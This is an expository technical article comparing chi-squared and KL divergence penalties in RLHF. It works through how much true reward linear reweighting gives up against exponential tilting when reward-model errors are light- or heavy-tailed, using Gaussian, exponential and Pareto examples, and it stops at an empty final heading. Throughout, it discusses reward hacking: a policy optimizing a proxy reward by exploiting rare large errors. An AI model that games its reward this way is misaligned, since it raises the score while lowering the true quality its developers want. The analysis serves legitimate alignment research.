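# How much true reward a chi-squared penalty gives up when reward errors are light-tailed

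## Proxy rewards, error tails and two ways of reweighting a policy

When developers train an AI system to score well on an imperfect measure of quality, they can add a chi-squared penalty to keep it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more common. Both penalties discourage change, but the chi-squared penalty discourages rare outputs with enormous scores much more strongly. This protects against mistaken scores, but it also limits the improvement available when the high scores are deserved.

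The usual example is a language model. Its developers want good answers but have no formula for measuring how good an answer is, so they collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model assigns a number to any response, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise that number. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its well-known weakness, described in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), is that it optimizes the reward model's score while the true reward stays unknown. A model with billions of parameters can quickly find shortcuts that raise the score but lower the real quality.

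Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the situation as a sum:

U = V + X

Here V is the true value of a response, meaning what the designers want; X is the error; and U is the proxy reward, which training optimizes. A response with V = 5 and X = 0 has the same proxy reward as one with V = 0 and X = 5, so the training signal is the same for both.

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs. For a single prompt, the reference policy is the language model's distribution over outputs before this training. The density ratio w is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, so w = 2 means that training has made the output twice as common. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of w under the reference policy (written E₀[w] below) is always 1. The true gain is the mean of V under the new policy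 minus its mean under the reference policy. This equals the covariance of w and V under the reference policy, so training helps to the extent that it puts extra weight on outputs that really are better.

### Two measures of departure

The two penalties measure the distance between the policies differently:

KL divergence = E₀[w log w]

chi-squared divergence = E₀[(w − 1)²]

Both are zero when w = 1 everywhere. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. (Conventions vary. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared divergence, which matters when comparing coefficients across papers.)

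The two divergences differ on rare outputs. Suppose a response has probability one in a million under the reference policy and one in a hundred under the new policy, with the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because it uses the logarithm of the ten-thousandfold increase, about 9.2, and weights it by the new policy's 1% probability. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

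A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, but the one-in-a-million response shows that the converse fails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the relevant facts about a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which never decrease as a parameter called the order rises. Order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared), so the KL divergence can never exceed log(1 + chi-squared).

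### The best policy under each penalty

The standard objective for reinforcement learning on language models, as Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give it, is the mean reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference policy. In terms of density ratios, the task is to choose w so as to maximize

E₀[wU] − b E₀[w log w], subject to E₀[w] = 1.

A large b keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small b lets it chase the score. Raising w slightly on one output adds reward at the rate U and penalty at the rate b(log w + 1). At the optimum the difference between these rates must be the same for every output; otherwise, moving probability from one output to another would improve the objective. So U − b log w is constant, which gives

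w = exp(U/b) / E₀[exp(U/b)].

This is exponential tilting, which Kwa and colleagues obtain with Lagrange multipliers.

For the chi-squared penalty, take the coefficient b/2 (the reason for the half appears below) and maximize

E₀[wU] − (b/2) E₀[(w − 1)²], subject to E₀[w] = 1 and w ≥ 0.

The penalty now grows at the rate b(w − 1). The same balancing argument makes U − b(w − 1) equal to some constant c on every output that keeps any probability, so

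w = 1 + (U − c)/b, or zero where that expression is negative.

This is linear reweighting. An output's weight rises linearly with U above the threshold c − b and is zero below it. The requirement that w average to 1 fixes c. If the rule eliminates no outputs, c is the mean of U, and each elimination raises it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this rule to choose among responses sampled from a language model. They estimate c by sorting the sampled scores and finding the constant that makes the weights average to 1. Both rules follow from a general formula that Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove for a broad class of divergences.

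If scores lie between 0 and R, the linear weight on a single output cannot exceed 1 + R/b, while the exponential weight can approach exp(R/b). With R/b = 10, those limits are 11 and about 22,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the same contrast, up to constant factors, for a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL terms.

### Five outputs, one with a very high score

Suppose the reference policy has five possible outputs. Four are common and score between 0 and 3. The fifth, E, appears 1% of the time and scores 10. The table shows each output's probability under the two rules, using two values of b for the exponential rule.

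| Output | Score U | Reference policy | Exponential, b = 1 | Linear, b = 1 | Exponential, b = 2.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 0% | 9.4% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 0.8% | 31.0% | 21.6% |
| D | 3 | 24% | 2.1% | 53.8% | 31.3% |
| E | 10 | 1% | 96.7% | 9.2% | 23.5% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 4.32 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At b = 1, the exponential rule makes the policy produce E almost every time. The linear rule (c = 1.76, so each weight is U − 0.76) drops A, makes D the most common output and raises E to about 9%.

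Setting b = 1 for both is not quite a fair comparison, though, because the exponential policy has moved about seven times as far in KL divergence. The last column compares the policies at matched KL, raising b to 2.42 for the exponential rule so that both have the same divergence. The gap narrows considerably, but the exponential rule still produces E two and a half times as often as the linear rule.

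Whether that is good depends on something the score does not reveal. Let the scores of A to D be accurate. If E really is worth 10, the true gain at matched KL is 2.29 for the exponential rule and 1.65 for the linear one, so the linear rule gives up 28% of the available gain. If E is worthless and its score is all error, the exponential rule gains 0.04, which is next to nothing, and the linear rule gains 0.82. (The exponential policy at b = 1 would do worse than the reference policy in that case, by 1.39.)

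Huang, Zhan and colleagues build a four-response example along the second line, in which a rare response with no true value gets the top score. When the KL penalty is weak, the exponential rule puts a large share of its probability on that response. The mixed penalty keeps the response's probability roughly proportional to its original probability.

### Light and heavy tails

The effect of errors over many outputs depends on how often large ones occur. This is described by the tail of X, which is the probability that X exceeds x as x grows. An error is light-tailed if this probability falls at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t.

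Four distributions serve as running cases.

| Error distribution | P(X > x) for large x | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | roughly exp(−x²/2) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | exp(−x) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | light |
| Lognormal (log X is standard Gaussian) | roughly exp(−(log x)²/2) | 1.1% | 0.14% | heavy |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | x⁻³ | 0.1% | 0.0125% | heavy |

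An error of 20 is about 22,000 times less likely than an error of 10 under the exponential distribution, but only about eight times less likely under the lognormal and the Pareto.

The exponential distribution is on the border between light and heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues use a finer scale, with tails bounded by a multiple of exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. Setting θ = 2 covers the Gaussian, θ = 1 covers the exponential, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The lognormal and Pareto distributions are too heavy for this scale because their tails eventually exceed any such bound. The border matters when choosing a penalty because, as Kwa and colleagues proved, heavy-tailed error can make a KL penalty fail completely.

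A language model with a limited context length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call such a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the term differently. They work with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. This is a property of the proxy reward as a whole and does not directly describe the error in it.

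### When the choice makes no difference

For a policy that stays close to the reference, the two rules are the same rule. Let m be the mean of U under the reference policy, and let b be large compared with the spread of U. Expanding the exponential gives

exp(U/b) / E₀[exp(U/b)] ≈ 1 + (U − m)/b,

with an error of order 1/b². (The expansion needs light-tailed scores, because otherwise the average in the denominator is infinite for every b.) Under the linear rule, a large b means that the cut-off at zero removes nothing, or so little that it has no effect at this order. Then c = m, and the weight is again 1 + (U − m)/b. Latham and Moharrami give the optimal weights for a whole family of power divergences that includes half the chi-squared divergence and has KL as a limit, and every member reduces to this same expression at first order.

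The penalties also agree when w is close to 1. E₀[w log w] is then approximately half of E₀[(w − 1)²], so the coefficient b/2 makes the chi-squared penalty match b times KL. Both rules therefore have a KL divergence of about Var(U)/(2b²) and a true gain of about Cov(U, V)/b, whatever the reason for the high scores. In the five-output example with b = 100, output E rises from 1% to 1.084% under the linear rule and to 1.088% under the exponential rule, a difference too small to matter in practice.

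The agreement breaks down once some scores lie several multiples of b above the mean, which is the range developers work in when they optimize hard. Before normalization, the factors exp((U − m)/b) and 1 + (U − m)/b are 1.105 and 1.1 for an output scoring b/10 above the mean, and 148 and 6 for one scoring 5b above it.

Hsu and colleagues reach a compatible result for their bounded rewards. When high scores are rare, their bounds give both rules the same gain at leading order, but give the exponential rule a larger gain at the next order. They conclude that light tails favour the exponential rule. This settles which rule does better under their assumptions, but not by how much, because they compare upper bounds on the loss in each case.

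A developer who chooses the chi-squared penalty is guarding against rare, enormous reward errors, usually without knowing whether the reward model makes any. If the errors are light-tailed and harmless, the developer needs to know how much true gain the linear rule gives up at the same KL divergence.

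## The loss when true value and error are both Gaussian

Suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent Gaussian variables under the reference policy. A higher proxy reward then always means a higher true value on average, so the linear rule's protection against huge errors is almost unnecessary. This makes it a good case for measuring how much true value that protection loses. At the same KL divergence, the linear rule gives up at most 10.6% of the true gain. At the same chi-squared divergence, it achieves a larger true gain. Most of the results needed for the comparison are already published, and the comparison itself is a direct calculation that needs only a table of the normal distribution and one numerical integral.

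### Why true gain follows proxy gain

Let V and X have mean zero, which only sets the zero point of each scale, and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The proxy reward U then has standard deviation σ = √(σ_V² + σ_X²). Let S = U/σ be the proxy reward in units of its standard deviation. The correlation between U and V is r = σ_V/σ. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour.

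For Gaussian variables, the average true value at a given proxy reward lies on a straight line:

E[V | U] = (σ_V²/σ²) U = r σ_V S

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and read it as a division of effort: optimization goes partly into value and partly into noise, in proportion to their variances. If σ_V = σ_X, half of any above-average proxy reward is real. (They also prove that the formula nearly holds for an error of another shape, provided that the error stays within a narrow range and V is Gaussian.)

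Both penalties produce weights that depend on an output only through its proxy reward. The average of wV is therefore the same as the average of w times E[V | U], which gives

true gain = r σ_V m, where m = E₀[wS].

The number m is the proxy gain in standard deviations. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves the covariance formula for true gain in general. In the Gaussian case, the covariance depends on the choice of rule only through m.

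A poor reward model shrinks both rules' gains by the same factor, so the percentage by which one rule beats the other does not depend on r. If the linear rule loses 10% with an excellent reward model, it also loses 10% with a bad one, although the absolute loss is smaller.

The formula also implies that true gain can never fall while proxy gain rises, but some experiments have found that it can. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a large one, which stood in for human judges. As they optimized against the small models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They concluded that the real errors either had a different distribution or involved some failure other than independent noise.

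Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With noiseless labels, the best true gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for exponential tilting and for picking the top-scoring response from a batch (R² between 0.97 and 0.99). Their model, which treats the task as a choice among independent Gaussian draws, predicts this pattern. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the fit concerns the amount of training data. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm also fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root). A Gaussian is a reasonable first model of the true value but a less safe model of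 the error.

### What each rule achieves

The exponential rule has weights proportional to exp(U/b), or exp(aS) with a = σ/b. For a standard Gaussian, the average of exp(aS) is exp(a²/2), so

w = exp(aS − a²/2).

Multiplying the normal density by this weight and completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance and with mean a. The exponential rule therefore slides the whole distribution of proxy rewards upward without changing its shape, and m = a. The KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy, which is m·m − m²/2, or

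KL = m²/2.

For the chi-squared divergence, the average of w² under the reference policy is exp(−m²) times the average of exp(2mS). That average is exp(2m²), so

chi-squared = exp(m²) − 1.

Since exp(U/b) is exp(V/b) times exp(X/b), and V and X are independent, exponential tilting also acts on each of them separately. The gain in true reward is σ_V²/b, whatever the size of the error, but a larger error increases the KL divergence. Of the total divergence, σ_V²/(2b²) comes from raising V and σ_X²/(2b²) comes from raising X, which adds no true reward.

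*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) measures the same trade-off by KL divergence from an ideal policy, the one produced by tilting by the true reward. If the true and approximate rewards are jointly Gaussian, tilting by the approximate reward leaves a fraction 1 − R² of the original divergence between the reference policy and the ideal one. R² is the share of the true reward's variance that the approximation explains, and it equals r² here once the proxy is rescaled to match E[V | U]. With a correlation of 0.7, tilting by the rescaled proxy therefore removes about half of the divergence.

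The linear rule takes a little more work. In standard units its weight is

w = (S − t)/Z for S above t, and zero otherwise.

The threshold t is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations of U from its mean, and Z is whatever constant makes the weights average to 1. Write φ for the normal density and Q(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. Since the integral of sφ(s) from t upward is φ(t),

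Z(t) = φ(t) − tQ(t).

The proxy gain needs the average of S times (S − t) over outputs above the threshold. Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussians, makes this easy. For a suitably smooth function g, the average of S·g(S) equals the average slope of g. (The proof is an integration by parts that uses φ′(s) = −sφ(s), and a kink in g does no harm.) Here g is flat below t and has slope 1 above it, so its average slope is simply the probability of landing above t. Hence

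m = Q(t)/Z(t).

The chi-squared divergence follows almost for free. Writing w² as w(S − t)/Z and averaging gives

chi-squared = (m − t)/Z − 1.

The KL divergence has no such formula for general t, so it requires integrating w log w against φ numerically. The case t = 0 can be solved exactly and is a useful check. There the rule discards the worse half of all outputs, m = √(π/2) = 1.253, the chi-squared divergence is π − 1 = 2.14, and the KL divergence is log 2 + ½ log π − γ/2 = 0.977 nats, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

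### Equal coefficients

The most obvious comparison uses the same coefficient b for both penalties. The linear weight then rises by σ/b for each standard deviation of proxy reward, so Z = b/σ. The proxy gain is σ/b = 1/Z under the exponential rule and Q(t)/Z under the linear rule. The linear rule's gain is therefore exactly Q(t) times the exponential rule's, where Q(t) is also the share of the reference policy's outputs above the cut-off.

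With b = 1.08σ, the linear rule keeps 84% of the outputs and gets 84% of the gain. Both figures fall to 50% with b = 0.40σ and to 2.3% with b = 0.0085σ.

The exponential policy in that last comparison is unrealistic. Its average proxy reward is 118 standard deviations above the mean, and its KL divergence is about 6,900 nats. For scale, Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so they reached only about 10 nats even at n = 60,000.

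The same value of b affects the gain differently under the two penalties. Halving b always doubles the exponential rule's gain, but the linear rule's gain responds less and less as fewer outputs remain to discard. *Steered Not Stirred* similarly notes that multiplying a score by a constant multiplies the leading term of the gain by the same constant, even though the ranking of outputs doesn't change. A developer who switched penalties and kept the old value of b would see a large drop in gain, and lowering b would recover most of it.

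### Equal KL divergence

At matched KL, exponential tilting has the higher gain. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) note in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that it remains optimal when a cap on KL divergence replaces the penalty.

In the Gaussian case the proof is short. Aouad and colleagues apply the same argument to true rewards. For any policy and any positive number a, a standard inequality says that a times the proxy gain m is at most KL plus log E₀[exp(aS)], which is KL + a²/2. Dividing by a and choosing a = √(2 KL) gives

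m ≤ √(2 KL).

The exponential rule reaches this limit exactly, since its KL divergence is m²/2. Every other rule falls short, and only the size of the shortfall remains to be determined. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) makes the more general point that a KL bound on improvement may not be tight for a policy whose tails satisfy a condition on its Rényi divergences.

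The table gives the shortfall for five thresholds. In each row the two policies have the same KL divergence. The last two columns show how different their chi-squared divergences are.

| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Linear m | Exponential m | Gain given up by linear | Chi-squared, linear | Chi-squared, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.487 | 0.523 | 7.0% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.777 | 0.864 | 10.1% | 0.64 | 1.11 |
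| 0 | 0.98 | 1.253 | 1.398 | 10.3% | 2.14 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.904 | 2.089 | 8.8% | 9.85 | 77 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 2.679 | 2.883 | 7.1% | 79 | about 4,070 |

The true gain is m times r σ_V. For example, if value and error both have standard deviation 1, then r is 0.707, and at t = 0 the true gain is 0.89 under the linear rule and 0.99 under the exponential rule.

The loss peaks at about 10.6%, near t = −0.4, where both policies have moved about two thirds of a nat. For smaller moves it shrinks towards zero, because the two rules agree to first order. The fraction lost is then roughly half the KL divergence in nats, which gives 0.5% at 0.01 nats and 7% at 0.14 nats.

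The loss also shrinks for very large moves, though slowly. It is 5.6% at 7 nats (t = 3) and still about 1.6% at 54 nats (t = 10). Raising the average proxy reward to t standard deviations takes about t²/2 nats under either rule. How a rule spreads its probability above t changes this by only about log t, which becomes small relative to t²/2 as t grows. In absolute terms, the gap never exceeds about 0.21 standard deviations of the proxy reward.

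To reach the same true gain, the linear policy needs at most 25% more KL than the exponential policy. This follows from the worst-case shortfall in gain of 10.6%, because KL under the exponential rule grows with the square of the gain. A developer who can accept the extra KL can switch to the linear rule and lower the coefficient without losing any true gain.

Best-of-n sampling is a good benchmark because developers use it routinely and don't think of it as wasteful. The expected maximum of n standard Gaussians is 1.029 for n = 4 and 2.508 for n = 100, which is about 9% and 7% below √(2 KL). The linear rule loses slightly more than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, but much less than the formulas for the weights would suggest. All these percentages assume that V is Gaussian, and the loss is different when the true value has other tails.

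### Equal chi-squared divergence

At t = 2, the exponential rule gains 7.6% more than the linear rule, but its chi-squared divergence is about 50 times as large (see the last two columns of the table). If chi-squared divergence is what's limited, it is more natural to compare the rules at equal chi-squared divergence instead.

Zhang and colleagues prove that threshold-linear weights maximize the average proxy reward under a cap on the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is equivalent to a cap on chi-squared. The linear rule therefore again gets more proxy reward than the exponential rule at the same chi-squared. The two rules have equal chi-squared when exp(m²) = (m_linear − t)/Z. At t = 0 both sides equal π, so the average proxy reward is √(log π) = 1.070 for the exponential rule and 1.253 for the linear rule.

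| Threshold t | Chi-squared | Linear m | Exponential m | Linear rule's advantage | KL, linear | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.777 | 0.703 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2.14 | 1.253 | 1.070 | 17% | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 9.85 | 1.904 | 1.544 | 23% | 2.18 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 79 | 2.679 | 2.093 | 28% | 4.16 | 2.19 |

The linear rule's advantage over the exponential rule grows with the threshold t, approaching a factor of √2, a 41% gain. For large t, the linear rule's average proxy reward is close to t, and its chi-squared divergence grows roughly as exp(t²/2). The exponential rule's divergence is about exp(m²) when its average proxy reward is m, so at the same divergence it reaches only m ≈ t/√2.

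The exponential rule does badly here because it gives very large weights to outputs that it hardly ever produces. Half of its average w² comes from outputs that score more than 2m standard deviations above the mean, which the exponential policy produces only about 0.2% of the time at m = 2.883. These outputs add almost nothing to its average reward, but their squared weights dominate the chi-squared divergence. The linear rule gives them smaller weights and loses little reward by doing so.

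The exponential rule therefore gains more per unit of KL divergence, while the linear rule gains more per unit of chi-squared divergence, and by a wider margin. Each rule is by construction the best one for its own divergence, so these rankings are not evidence about the errors in the reward model.

In the Gaussian case, two policies with the same proxy gain have exactly the same true gain, so the rules tie when compared at equal proxy gain. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare different optimization methods, since reinforcement learning in their experiments used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike.

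### Which divergence has a practical meaning

If V and X were independent and Gaussian, weakening the penalty would always increase true value under both rules, so there would be no reason to limit either divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty the true value grows without limit for a wider class of independent, light-tailed errors. A real developer limits divergence for some reason that the Gaussian case leaves out, and the choice of unit should depend on that reason.

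One possible reason is the number of samples needed to imitate a new policy without training it. A developer can do this by importance sampling, which means drawing many responses from the reference policy and reweighting them. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that accurate estimates need roughly exp(KL) samples, and that in a fairly general setting this many is also enough. A policy at 4.16 nats corresponds to about 64 samples, whichever rule produced it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies this result to the probabilities of rare events, explains that a smaller sample usually misses the outputs that carry most of the weight, and the estimate comes out too low.

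Phan and colleagues study a version of this for language models called soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with exponential weights. They prove that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds that of the fully tilted policy. They also estimate this divergence using only the normalized weights. On average, the estimate is at least the true value and exceeds the fully tilted policy's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Their result needs no upper limit on the weights. KL is therefore a meaningful and measurable budget for someone drawing samples, and the relevant loss for the linear rule is 7% to 10% over most of the useful range.

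Suppose a developer wants to estimate how good a new policy would be, using people's ratings of 10,000 responses from the reference policy. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates chi-squared divergence to the effective sample size, which is the number of samples drawn directly from the new policy that would be about equally informative. The usual approximation divides the number of samples by 1 + chi-squared. For the two policies in the last row of the matched-KL table, the 10,000 ratings are about as informative as 125 direct ratings of the linear policy and 2.5 of the exponential one.

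This result is compatible with the figure of 64 samples because the two use different standards of accuracy. The chi-squared divergence controls the mean squared error, to which rare, huge weights contribute heavily. *Beyond exponential tilting* includes a case where the mean squared error is infinite, but the KL divergence is finite and the exp(KL) result still applies. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) compares the two divergences and finds that the required number of samples depends on which functions are being estimated. A developer who needs a single evaluation to be dependable has good reason to care about chi-squared.

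The remaining reason is the one that motivated the penalty, distrust of the reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that chi-squared is the right measure here because, unlike KL, it quantifies how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy carries over to a new policy. The simplest form of the argument uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average error under the new policy can exceed its average under the reference policy by at most

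σ_X √(chi-squared).

This limit holds for any error with standard deviation σ_X, regardless of its distribution or how it depends on V. σ_X and the KL divergence alone don't give such a limit, because a heavy-tailed error can have a finite standard deviation and still make a KL penalty ineffective.

In the last row of the matched-KL table, the limit on the increase in average error is 8.9σ_X for the linear policy and 64σ_X for the exponential one. The actual increases in the Gaussian case with σ_V = σ_X are far smaller, at 1.9σ_X and 2.0σ_X respectively. The sevenfold difference between the limits therefore protects only a developer who doubts that the errors are Gaussian. A developer who trusts the Gaussian model but stops training early because of the limit gives up more true value, separate from the 7% to 10% loss.

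## The loss when the true value has other tails

The linear rule's loss is capped at 10.6% only when the true value V is Gaussian. If the error stays Gaussian and independent but V is exponential, the linear rule gives up as much as 27% of the true gain at matched KL. If V is Pareto instead, there is no limit to how much a chi-squared penalty can give up. The exponential rule can also do worse than the linear rule when answers are simply right or wrong.

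### Exponential tilting separates value from error

The factorization of the exponential weight into exp(V/b) and exp(X/b) does not require V to be Gaussian, only independent of X. V therefore ends up with exactly the distribution it would have if the scores contained no error, and the Gaussian error still costs σ_X²/(2b²) nats:

total KL = KL from tilting V + σ_X²/(2b²)

The linear rule instead weights each output by a sum of V and X, cut off at zero, so how much it favours a good output depends on that output's error.

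The factorization gives a short proof of a theorem by Kwa and colleagues: if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value under a KL penalty grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Since V is tilted as if there were no error, the tilted policy maximizes the mean of V minus b times the KL divergence spent on V. Compare it with a policy that keeps only the outputs with V above some level c. That policy has a mean above c and a KL divergence of log(1/P(V > c)). The tilted policy must do at least as well, so

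mean of V under tilting ≥ c − b log(1/P(V > c)).

As b shrinks, the last term vanishes and the mean reaches at least c. Since c can be any number, the mean has no limit. (The proof in the paper splits the outputs at the median score, and its last step takes for granted that the mean of V goes to infinity. The theorem also needs the tilted policy to exist for every b, which fails for an exponential V, but there the mean passes every bound even sooner.)

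The first step of the proof uses independence, and the result can fail without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard Gaussian and the error is a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But only mediocre outputs can now score above their true value, and tilting multiplies their weight by an extra exp(2/b²). As b shrinks, the mean of V approaches 1 and goes no higher, whereas with an independent error of the same size it would grow as 1/b. (Kwa and colleagues select outputs above a score threshold instead of tilting, and give the limit as 0. It works out at 1 there too, but they are right that the gain stalls.) The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier version of this work, concludes from the example that removing the error from the best outputs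 makes the result fail.

Dependence between value and error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that when the two are correlated Gaussians and V has the larger variance, selecting ever higher scores still raises the true value without limit. Under exponential tilting, the gain in the Gaussian case is Cov(U, V)/b, which is positive whenever score and value are positively correlated. A reader commenting on the post objects that real errors are worse behaved. An expert's rating may be reliable for ordinary proposals but worthless for one written to manipulate the expert, so its error is nothing like independent noise.

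### An exponential true value

Now let V be exponential with mean 1, so that P(V > v) = exp(−v), and let the error be negligible. Tilting by exp(V/b) turns this into another exponential distribution with a larger mean M = b/(b − 1). The log of the density ratio is V/b − log M, and its average under the new policy is

KL = M − 1 − log M.

As b falls towards 1, M goes to infinity. For b of 1 or less the KL-penalized objective has no maximum.

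Under the linear rule with a threshold t of at least zero, the new policy's values are t plus a gamma-distributed amount with mean 2. Hence M = t + 2. The KL divergence is t + 1 − γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is again Euler's constant, so

M = KL + 1.577.

This holds from 0.42 nats upward, where the threshold reaches zero. Subtracting the reference mean of 1 gives the gains.

| KL (nats) | Linear gain | Exponential gain | Gain given up by linear |
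|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.15 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.58 | 3.51 | 26% |
| 5 | 5.58 | 7.09 | 21% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 12.61 | 16% |

The loss peaks at about 27%, near 1.4 nats, which is two and a half times the Gaussian maximum. Beyond that, the percentage loss shrinks, but the absolute loss, log M − 0.577, grows without limit. The same expression gives the extra KL that the linear rule needs to match the exponential rule's gain. For example, matching the gain at 2 nats takes 2.93 nats.

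The linear policy's values have a standard deviation of only 1.41, however high its threshold. The exponential policy's values have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so much of its gain comes from a few outputs with very high values. At 5 nats, outputs with values above 20 contribute 29% of its mean, and the reference policy produces such outputs about twice in a billion attempts.

Best-of-n sampling does almost exactly as well as the linear rule here. The best of n exponential draws has a mean of about log n + 0.577. Subtracting the reference mean of 1 and rewriting log n in terms of best-of-n's KL divergence gives a gain of about KL + 0.577 − 1/(2n), which differs from the linear rule's gain only in the last term. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the best reward attainable at each KL divergence for a safety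 task and a summarization task, and found best-of-n close to that limit throughout. If those rewards had exponential upper tails, best-of-n should have fallen visibly short of the limit, by about a quarter. This is only weak evidence against exponential tails, because they estimated the limit from samples of the reference policy, which miss the rare outputs that would raise it.

They also prove that the gain under exponential tilting is exactly b times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and conclude that the familiar square-root relation between gain and KL does not always hold. For example, when V is exponential, the gain grows slightly faster than KL itself.

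Adding a Gaussian error changes little. The error causes a loss of σ_X²/(2b²), which is always less than half the error's variance, in nats, because b stays above 1. For an error with standard deviation 1, the loss under the exponential rule is therefore less than half a nat, however large the gain. When V is Gaussian, the loss is instead a fixed share of the gain.

### A Pareto true value

Some true values are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns have heavy tails, and an agent trained on clipped rewards would have no incentive to respond to huge gains or losses. Let V be a Pareto variable with exponent 3 and minimum 1, so that P(V > v) = v⁻³. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87.

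The reference policy produces an output worth more than 1,000 once in a billion attempts, and these outputs are worth 1,500 on average. If a new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its true gain is about 15. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷) minus a small correction, or 0.15 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or about 100,000.

At 0.15 nats the linear rule gains 0.65. Gains far above 15 are possible at a similar KL divergence. Moving half a percent of the probability onto outputs with values above a million gains 7,500 at 0.18 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has a mean as large as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. Their construction moves probability k/v onto outcomes above v, for a fixed k. This raises the mean by about k or more, and the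 KL divergence is roughly (k/v) log(1/P(V > v)) nats. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(V > v)) grows more slowly than v, so the divergence approaches zero as v increases. Their paper presents this as a danger because the extreme scores it considers come from error. When extreme scores come from true value, the increase in the mean is a gain the developer could actually obtain.

The chi-squared penalty rules all of this out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true gain is at most the standard deviation of V times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a divergence of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87. The linear rule's own figures are simple for thresholds t of at least 1:

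gain = 3t − 1.5, KL = log 2 + 3 log t, chi-squared = 4t³ − 1.

It gains 1.5 at 0.69 nats and 65 at 10 nats, which would look excellent beside a Gaussian V. But at any of these KL divergences a policy without the chi-squared penalty could in principle gain a million, so the percentage given up can be as close to 100% as one likes. (The comparison is with other policies of the same KL divergence, since exponential tilting itself does not exist here. The average of exp(V/b) is infinite for every b.)

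This opportunity remains when the error is Gaussian. If an output scores 1,000, almost all of that score comes from its true value, because a Gaussian error essentially never gets that large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reports that if the error is independent of V and has a tail lighter than exponential, selecting ever higher scores raises the true value without limit, whatever the tail of V.

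### Finding the rare outputs

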